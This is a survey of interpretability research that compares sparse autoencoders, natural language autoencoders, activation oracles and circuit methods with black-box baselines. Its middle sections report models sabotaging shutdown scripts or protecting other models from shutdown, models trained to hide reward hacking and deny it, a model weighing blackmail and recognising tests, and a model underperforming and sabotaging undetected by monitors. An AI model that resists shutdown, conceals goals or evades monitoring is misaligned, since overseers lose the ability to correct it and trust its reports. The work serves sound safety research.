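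Google DeepMind's team reports that CAFT can prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on examples of a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The method works only if researchers can identify the unwanted concept's directions. If the model also represents the concept elsewhere in its activations, it may still learn to rely on the concept during fine-tuning.

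These cases and the Sonnet 4.5 audit all involve an obstacle to prompting or to collecting better data. Good examples of regular expressions were hard to isolate, and the cue in the fine-tuning data could not be removed. Realistic tests are hard to write for a model that can recognise text produced by a language model, and DeepMind's team says this ability rules out most cheap ways of making them. AxBench had no such obstacle, because a developer could describe each concept in a sentence and generate examples of it for a fraction of a cent each.

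Even when prompting fails, it makes sense to try difference in means before training an SAE. SAE latents did best on regular expressions, but in the Sonnet 4.5 audit a direction computed from two sentences did at least as well as latents from an SAE that Anthropic had trained on the model.

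## Explaining behaviour and finding what nobody thought to look for

Every method compared so far starts from something a researcher can name. A researcher who wants to know why a model did something odd, or whether it has a fault that nobody suspects, does not yet know what to label or contrast. An SAE still works here because it builds its dictionary without labels. The researcher can run it on a puzzling response, see which latents are active, and form a guess. The baseline is then any simpler way of forming guesses, such as reading the model's reasoning, questioning the model, or running it on many prompts.

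While using an SAE to study why models invent facts, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando came across latents that seemed to be active on the name of a person or thing only if the model knew facts about it, and others that seemed to be active only if it didn't. Steering with these latents made the model invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, or claim ignorance on easy questions. Google DeepMind's team, which supervised the project, says there are many ways to find a vector that disrupts a model's "I don't know", but it found this one more interesting because the search had nothing to do with refusing to answer.

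One good discovery doesn't show that SAEs are the best tool for finding them. In a discussion with Marks, another researcher said it was still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than black-box methods, which need less access to the model and have no large upfront cost. Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated, and more to known problems for which good data are hard to collect. For example, it may be hard to collect data that distinguish a model that tells people what it believes from one that tells them what it thinks they believe. Someone else in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common if developers put as much effort into data as into interpretability.

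### A model that disabled its shutdown script

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotage a script meant to shut them down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a brief attempt to explain this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the team's version of the test, the model solves a series of maths problems at a command line, requesting each one with a command. On its third request, it learns that its next request will shut down the machine. It has not yet submitted its answers, so obeying means failing the task. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it immediately requested another problem. They counted anything else as resistance, including a harmless look through the files, so these figures overstate how often it attempted sabotage. They ran each version 1,000 times.

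| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a statement that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

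White-box methods take a lot of resources to apply to a model this large, so the researchers began by reading what Gemini wrote after the shutdown message. In the version with an advance warning, whenever Gemini failed to comply, it had written that it needed to finish its task or at least save its work. The researchers guessed that it could not tell which instruction took priority. When they used a prompt that made the priority clear, Gemini stopped resisting, and the same prompt worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs.

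The new prompt also included an instruction to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes issued no command at all, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. This second clarification may account for part of the rise from 84% to 100%. Zero cases of resistance in 1,000 runs are also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

The results count against a drive to survive for its own sake, since Gemini complied when it had nothing left to finish and when it learned that it would be wiped. A commenter proposed a related explanation that also fits every row of the table. Gemini may have realised that avoiding shutdown would help it complete the task, but given more weight to a clear order. One of the researchers replied that such reasoning about the task was enough to explain the results, and that they therefore offered no evidence of a more general tendency to avoid shutdown.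 The commenter found the reasoning worrying in itself, because more capable models could apply it to many other goals, and developers cannot write a prompt that forbids every harmful shortcut.

The explanation does not fit every model. Palisade's follow-up, *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, reported that clearer instructions reduced resistance, but that OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's prompts and found that they worked less well than its own, so the wording accounts for some of the disagreement. But Palisade later found that some Codex models, which OpenAI designed for programming, occasionally resisted even when given instructions like DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's team speculates that these models treat the script as a coding puzzle, but can't investigate because it has no access to their internals.

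*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, and reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 also sometimes sabotaged the shutdown. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Grok 4's rate of resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions, which is hard to explain by unclear priorities.

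Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other models from being shut down. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being* (2026) reports that their prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task. Gemini 3 Flash nevertheless disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of positive interactions with the other model. This suggests that researchers should investigate each case of shutdown resistance separately, though it doesn't refute DeepMind's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because protecting another model is a different behaviour.

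### The auditing game

In the shutdown study, nobody knew the right answer, so the researchers could only test predictions based on their explanation. In an auditing game, the organisers know the answer because they have trained a model organism to have a hidden trait. They then ask investigators to find the trait.

Marks and colleagues organised a well-known game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal this objective. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how training scores answers instead of doing what the developers want. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of investigators discovered the objective.

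Google DeepMind's team admires the game and counts the extraction of a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs. However, the investigators received a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were the suspicious ones that gave the model its objective, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search" (a search for passages by their meaning). The team doubts that this would work on a real model with a hidden goal, because its training data might contain no such obvious documents.

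Marks agrees that semantic search was a good baseline in his own game. He sees this less as evidence against SAEs in particular than as a sign that people can learn more about training data without interpretability than he had realised. He therefore thinks interpretability beats the alternatives on fewer tasks than he had expected.

Black-box methods have also failed at auditing games. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game from 2025, by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

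### Benchmarks for hidden knowledge and behaviour

People who have played an auditing game know the answer and can't play it again, which makes it hard to compare many tools. Researchers have therefore replaced the human investigators with language models.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they knew it. In one family, the models wrote replies that made sense only if the user was female, but said they did not know the user's gender. The researchers then tested which techniques helped another language model guess the secret. Prefill attacks, a black-box technique, performed best in all settings.

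AuditBench includes more kinds of behaviour and models that conceal them better. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or encouraging users to become emotionally attached. They implanted the behaviour by training the model on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess. The milder version of this training only showed the model good evasive answers, while the stricter version also penalised confessions. Using every combination of behaviour and training methods produced 56 models.

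The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool. The table shows some of the results. A "helper" is another language model that wrote a varied set of inputs for the technique and returned all the outputs to the investigator.

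| Investigator's tools | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of the conversation, with helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box techniques. Without the helper, none of them improved on chat, because the investigator used them badly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs where it could have used text completion (having the model continue raw text instead of answering a user), it never did. Some tools also distracted the investigator. For example, steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those.

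White-box tools helped mainly on the easier models. On models trained on documents, with the milder training against confessions, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. On models trained on demonstrations, with the stricter training, no tool, black-box or white-box, improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

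SAEs provided little overall benefit on any type of model, but they helped in individual cases. One model's hidden behaviour was to express scepticism towards specific AI laws. On the easier version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE, where latents related to AI governance led it to ask about AI policy. However, prefilling with a helper succeeded in 15 runs. Another model hard-coded the answers to software tests and presented them as complete solutions. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a good clue, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

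These results partly depend on how the researchers set up each method. They applied the SAE to a fixed set of 50 general prompts, while the helper could write new inputs in response to the investigator's hints. If a behaviour appears only in a particular situation, the relevant latent may never activate on those prompts. A human expert or a more capable investigator model might also make better use of an SAE's clues. Even so, anyone who wants to show that an SAE is useful for auditing now has to compare it with a black-box technique that includes a helper, because chat alone is too weak a baseline.

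### Tools that describe activations in words

An SAE gives the investigator a list of latents to interpret, while some newer tools produce sentences. An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Researchers train it on activations from texts whose content they know, such as a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model), so they can check its answers. They then ask it about things they do not know, relying on the skill to generalise. Activation oracles were among the better white-box tools in AuditBench and improved on chat for eight of the 14 behaviours.

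A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) can learn without known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several Claude models. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser $V$ receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor $R$ receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error:

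$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

The design resembles an SAE with a paragraph of text in place of the latents. Training takes two stages, because an untrained verbaliser has never received an activation as input and writes nonsense. In the first stage, the researchers train the verbaliser and reconstructor on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. The reconstructions then explain about 30–40% of the variance in the activations. The second stage uses reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from these descriptions. After this stage, the NLAs' reconstructions explain 60–80% of the variance.

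Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as possibly a non-native speaker, and in one conversation they mentioned Russian before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and later found such examples. An automatic search for mismatched languages could have found the same data, but only if someone had thought to run it.

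In another case, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this account. The researchers recommend using NLAs this way, to generate hypotheses quickly and then test them with other methods.

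NLAs may also reveal suspicions that a model doesn't express. When Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer in a simulated scenario, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's descriptions did. Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether the NLA's measurements changed as expected. Signs of suspicion appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. But the NLA also flagged two of 50 ordinary programming conversations, both about designing evaluations. Apparently, a conversation about testing can trigger a flag even when the model doesn't suspect that it is being tested.

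The researchers also gave NLAs to AI agents investigating the model from Marks's auditing game. These agents found the cause of the model's misbehaviour more often than agents with the baseline tools, and could succeed without access to the training data. This answers DeepMind's objection about semantic search, at least for this model.

### Invented explanations

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For example, one description of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. Such errors occur partly because NLAs are trained to produce descriptions from which a reconstructor can rebuild the activation, and even the wrong source helps it identify the subject as Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions, removing true ones harmed reconstruction the most, but removing false ones on a related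 subject harmed it more than removing unrelated ones. They advise readers to trust general themes more than specific details, and to give more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a direct test of this weakness, in which a language model chose between the true description of an activation and an alternative. When the alternative described a different activation, the model chose the true description in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description of the same activation with one or more claims changed to be false, the model chose the true description only 56–64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A description can therefore contain a lot of information about an activation without giving readers a reliable way to tell which of its claims are true.

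Researchers disagree about whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details became more common even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen proposes training the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that a description could fit, and reports that this slowed the growth of invented details in three families of open models.

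Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried a more direct remedy. Near the end of training, they had another language model reward claims it could verify and penalise false ones. The descriptions became much more accurate. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

These studies mostly check claims about the model's input text. An investigator usually wants to know about the model's reasoning, and there is no text to check claims about that reasoning against. Rewarding accurate statements about the input text may make the rest of a description more reliable, or merely more convincing.

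Bazzani and Mossing also compared NLAs with asking the model directly. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a piece of writing and asked for the author's age group, the period when a book was written or an essay writer's native language. They then asked the same questions but replaced the text with an NLA's descriptions of a few of the model's own activations. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the questions. Its activations therefore contained information missing from its direct answers.

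Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. Someone who only wants to know when a book was written is therefore better off using a stronger model than an NLA. But this isn't possible when the model under study is the most capable one available, and an NLA may be more useful then.

More training did not always make NLAs more useful to auditors. All the researchers' measures improved during the first 100 steps, but some later got worse even as reconstruction kept improving. Training rewards whatever helps rebuild the activation, and a plain description of the text can do that better than an account of the model's reasoning. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to the usefulness of NLAs, as it is for SAEs.

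### Explaining ordinary behaviour

Auditing benchmarks use models with behaviours implanted by narrow fine-tuning, which can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests the same kinds of tool on behaviour that nobody implanted.

They ran open models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had another language model pick out unexpected responses. An AI agent then investigated each one by editing the prompt and sampling new responses. In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a function called randomNum(10, 2) as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names "max" and "min" had evidently caused the mistake, which appeared in only one of 30 responses after the agent changed them to "a" and "b".

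The researchers used these experiments to test activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, then predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. It did this without any of the tools and with each one. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the difference was at most 15.

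None of the tools improved the predictions for Gemma or Qwen3-8B. Using predictors from OpenAI and Google made no difference, nor did having Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight. Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles, so the team had good reason to hope for a better result.

The tools affected the predictions, but they missed the relevant information or misled Opus often enough to offset the cases in which they helped. Their outputs nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. Only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour had NLA descriptions that explicitly stated a cause. When someone uses an NLA or an SAE to explain a response, seeing two concepts in the activations does not show that one led to the other.

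The study is a limited test of these tools. The predictor could read activations but not alter them, which ruled out steering. The investigations also started from responses that looked strange to a reader, which excluded faults that don't show in the output. For the kind of question they did cover, editing the prompt and rerunning the model worked best. A full investigation cost one or two dollars.

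### How long reasoning will remain readable

Much of the case for starting with simple methods depends on the chain of thought being informative, and it is already an imperfect source. Karvonen and colleagues investigated reasoning models and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from the visible reasoning, and some cases in which the reasoning was unfaithful. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* mentions a 2025 paper, co-signed by several OpenAI researchers, that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

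OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is clearly harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

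Those failures came from tests that pushed the model to hide, and OpenAI says Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But Astra's system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, reports that monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard tests, and it covers conditions in which nobody altered the signals available to the monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a further finding that monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and takes this to suggest that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning.

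The loss would affect some simple methods more than others. In the shutdown study, the researchers got their hypothesis from Gemini's reasoning but tested it by changing the prompt. Such experiments still work when the reasoning is uninformative or absent, and Karvonen and colleagues ran most of theirs on models that wrote no reasoning before answering. The experiments become less reliable if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, and Astra's ability to underperform undetected suggests this could happen.

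OpenAI concludes that the field needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. That strengthens the case for developing methods that read activations, but doesn't show that existing ones can do this auditing. White-box tools did worse than chat on the AuditBench models most strictly trained not to confess, which were modified versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a far weaker model than Astra.

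Future models may also put less of their reasoning into text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes concern about Astra's use of a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without producing text. The experts it quotes feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until models did all their reasoning in activations, though they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Google DeepMind's team considers detecting deception in reasoning done in activations extremely important, but in December 2025 it thought the subject was difficult to study productively because nobody knew what such models would look like.

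## Reverse-engineering a network into circuits

Researchers look for circuits to learn how one step in a network's computation leads to the next. They pick one behaviour, find the parts of the network that produce it, and intervene on those parts to test their explanation of what each one does. The ambitious goal is to eventually do this for everything a network computes.

### How researchers find and test a circuit

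Reverse-engineering a network into circuits starts with a narrow behaviour and a number that measures it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, it should write "are" rather than "is". A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the researchers subtracted the wrong verb's logit from the right verb's.

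They then *ablate* parts of the network, overwriting each part's output so that it no longer carries information about the input. The parts that matter most for the logit difference form the candidate circuit. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit to see whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour, and ablate only the circuit to see whether it is necessary.

The crudest way to ablate a part is to set its output to zero. This can disrupt later parts of the network that rely on its usual output, even if that output has nothing to do with the task. In *mean ablation*, researchers instead set the output to its average over a reference set of texts, which removes whatever varies between the texts and keeps whatever is constant. Arora and colleagues score the result as

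$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the average logit difference of the intact model, $m(C)$ is the average when only the circuit keeps its normal values, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the average when every part under study is ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. For the *completeness* score, researchers replace $m(C)$ with the average when the circuit is ablated and the rest keeps its normal values, so a perfect circuit scores 0.

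Suppose three parts of a network determine the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". On plural sentences, part A adds 3 and part C adds 1, and on singular sentences they subtract the same amounts. Part B adds 2 on every sentence. Someone claims that A alone is the circuit and tests this on plural sentences. For mean ablation, they average each part's output over equal numbers of singular and plural sentences.

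| Ablation | Intact model | Only A kept | All ablated | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Mean | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Zero ablation penalises the circuit for leaving out B, although B carries no information about the subject. The result also depends on the reference texts. If the researcher averaged over plural sentences only, A's average would be 3, ablating A would change nothing, and the formula would give 0/0.

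A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 can also contain mistakes. If a researcher leaves out one part that raises the logit difference and another that lowers it by the same amount, the omissions cancel. Errors in opposite directions on different sentences cancel too, because the formula averages over sentences before dividing.

*Causal scrubbing* is a stricter test. Researchers replace the value of every part they consider irrelevant with its value on a randomly chosen text. They also swap values that their explanation treats as equivalent. For example, if they claim that a neuron signals only whether the subject is plural, they replace its value on one plural-subject sentence with its value on another. If the explanation is correct, the model should perform as well as before.

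An explanation can pass mean ablation but fail this test. Suppose B adds 2 on every sentence in the task but is equally likely to add −4 or 8 on other text. Its average is still 2, so mean ablation over general text leaves the total at 5. If the researcher instead inserts random values of B and keeps C at its average, the total is −1 or 11, and the model chooses the wrong verb half the time. The explanation fails because it omits the requirement that B stay near 2.

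### The indirect object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads, completes text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the indirect object, Mary. On 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the correct name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

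They worked backwards from the output using *path patching*. They ran the model on one sentence, but along a single route, such as from a particular head to the output, they substituted the head's value from a similar sentence with different names. If this greatly reduced the logit difference between the two names, the route was important. They then looked for the heads that influenced the ones they had just found.

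The circuit works in three steps. Some heads detect that John appears twice. Others pass this information to the last position, where it stops a third group, the name mover heads, from attending to John. The name movers therefore attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

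For mean ablation, Wang and colleagues averaged activations over sentences with three unrelated names. In the original sentences, one name always appears twice, so averaging over those would have preserved the information the circuit uses.

The finished circuit contains 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads push against the right answer, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. Backup heads copy the name only when the researchers ablate the regular name movers. The circuit doesn't explain the MLPs, which the researchers left running. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The circuit did much better than a simpler one on the researchers' own tests but failed the hardest test.

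### Attribution graphs

Tracing one behaviour through 144 heads by hand took considerable work, and current models are much larger. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) automates much of this work and demonstrates the method on an 18-layer language model. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder to form a *replacement model*. For a given prompt, it holds fixed how much each position draws from each earlier one. The effect of one latent on another is then a simple multiplication, so the researchers can calculate how much each latent contributed to the output and draw the attribution graph.

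Researchers have applied the method to production models, and several organisations, including EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended it, according to Neuronpedia, which hosts interpretability tools. Working at this scale makes the results less faithful, however, because the graph describes the replacement model rather than the original. According to Knowledge Atlas' summary of *Circuit Tracing*, the largest replacement model's most likely next token matches the original's 50% of the time. Researchers therefore have to confirm what they see in a graph by intervening on the original model.

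Holding the attention fixed also means that the graph shows what information a head moved, but not why it attended where it did. In the sentence about Mary and John, the interesting step is the one that stops the name movers from attending to John, and the graph would include the result of that step without explaining it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain attention. Gao and his co-authors at OpenAI still find that these explanations are usually not simple, because the computation is spread over many heads.

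A cross-layer transcoder can also misrepresent how the model reached an output while predicting that output correctly. Each latent can write to several later layers, so a latent that responds to Dallas could contribute directly to the answer "Austin", even if the original model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a toy network whose true computation was known. The usual penalty on active latents can encourage the shortcut, since skipping a step may require fewer of them. The paper also reports preliminary signs of the problem in real language models, where transcoders limited to one layer sometimes gave a sharply different account of the same behaviour. Anyone using a graph to show that a model reasoned in two steps should therefore check the middle step by changing it in the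 original model.

### Weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* explains a small network in much finer detail, but the network is one that Gao and colleagues trained for the purpose. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, an automatic procedure searched for the smallest set of *nodes* that could still perform it. A node is a single neuron or a single entry in one of the lists of numbers that the network passes around, and an *edge* is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes. The procedure fixed every node outside the set at its average over the whole pretraining dataset, which is a harder test than averaging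 over sentences built for the task. The resulting circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary dense models with the same pretraining loss, pruned the same way.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
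2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the current position. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections play no part in the task. Gao and colleagues found that some of the nodes kept the same meaning across all the training data, but others did not.

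The circuit for closing lists could be tested more rigorously because it led to a prediction about new inputs. In Python, a list inside another list needs two closing brackets at its end. The model estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, then checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens only 0.05. The researchers predicted that a long nested list would make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same error. The researchers also made the model close too many brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

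Someone testing the model on lists of many lengths could have found the first failure without looking inside. But the researchers knew from the circuit where to look, and their prediction could easily have been wrong. Its success is therefore better evidence that they understood the model than the size of the circuit is.

The researchers also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense model, with bridges that translated activations between the two. They then changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string. When they translated this change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers, so this is a first step towards explaining models that people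 use.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is largely because modern processors do most of their arithmetic on large solid blocks of numbers, and a matrix with scattered nonzero weights wastes that capacity. Gao and colleagues think that better software would narrow the gap but never close it, and they do not expect sparse models to match the most capable ones. Removing more weights from a model of a given size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

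The circuits also do not fully pass causal scrubbing. Gao and colleagues found that replacing supposedly irrelevant nodes with random values hurt the circuits' performance much more than replacing them with averages (mean ablation). They argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. In one respect it is also stricter than the common method of replacing a value with its value on a paired prompt. In one task, the model must recall whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both prompts in each pair use the same variable name. Swapping values between them leaves the name intact, so this method misses the parts of the network that copy the name.

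### Ordinary neurons as the baseline

Transcoders and weight-sparse training are responses to the belief that the neurons of ordinary models are too tangled to use. Arora and colleagues tested that belief by comparing neurons with SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that earlier studies had put neurons at a disadvantage in two ways.

An MLP expands each activation into a longer list of numbers, one per neuron, then compresses that list into its output. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of this output as units. Arora and colleagues used the neurons instead and needed about 100 times fewer units for an equally good circuit.

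The second disadvantage was in how researchers chose the neurons. Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would take too long, so researchers usually estimate each one's importance:

$$\text{importance} = \left(v(x) - v(x')\right) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here $v(x)$ is the neuron's value on the original sentence, $v(x')$ is its value when the subject is switched from singular to plural or the reverse, and the last term is how quickly the logit difference changes with the neuron's value. If the value rises by 2 and each unit adds 0.3 to the logit difference, the estimate is 0.6. This sensitivity is hard to measure well in a deep network. The usual method averages it over several intermediate values. Arora and colleagues replaced that method with one that treats the network's non-linear steps as if they were linear, but they still tested the resulting circuits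 on the original model.

With both changes, neurons matched SAE latents. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. The team also reports supporting results on two Gemma 2 models.

Arora and colleagues then repeated one of Anthropic's best-known attribution-graph studies without a transcoder. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups Anthropic reported in a different model. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Only the group for the general concept of a state did not change the model's top answer when suppressed.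 In most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of one neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

The researchers measured how many units a circuit needs, which does not show that neurons are as easy to understand as latents. In the Texas example, they set aside more than 90% of the neurons when choosing which to interpret, and they acknowledge that reasonably thorough circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to read easily. Agreement in sentences built from templates is also a simple task. Even so, given this result, anyone who trains SAEs or transcoders to trace circuits should report how well neurons do with an equally good search. According to Arora and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing* did not include this comparison. A researcher new to a model can start with neurons without training anything.

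*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports an even smaller circuit for agreement in Pythia-1B, with 18 neurons and one attention head. The researchers selected it from a set of components with about 6,000 times as many neurons, and it did nearly as well as the full set. They warn that it is not the complete mechanism, because another attention head and some neurons that respond to prepositions also carry information about agreement.

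### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, thinks the field has put too much effort into partly understanding huge models and too little into fully understanding small ones. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC more or less understands one with 32 parameters, but its researchers failed to understand one with 432 despite substantial effort.

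For ARC, understanding a network requires an explanation that lets someone calculate the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. One test of such an estimate is whether it is at least as precise as one obtained by running the network on random examples with the same amount of computation. This baseline is hard to match because these networks run so fast. Testing a network with 95.3% accuracy on 10,000 random inputs takes almost no time and typically gives a figure within about 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy.

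The networks that ARC has studied most read a list of numbers one at a time and find the position of the second largest. The smallest has 10 parameters and handles lists of two, so it only has to find the smaller number. ARC showed that its output follows a different linear rule in each of six regions of possible inputs. In four of the regions, the signs and relative sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network compares the numbers using coefficients that differ by about one part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes only when the numbers are almost equal. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

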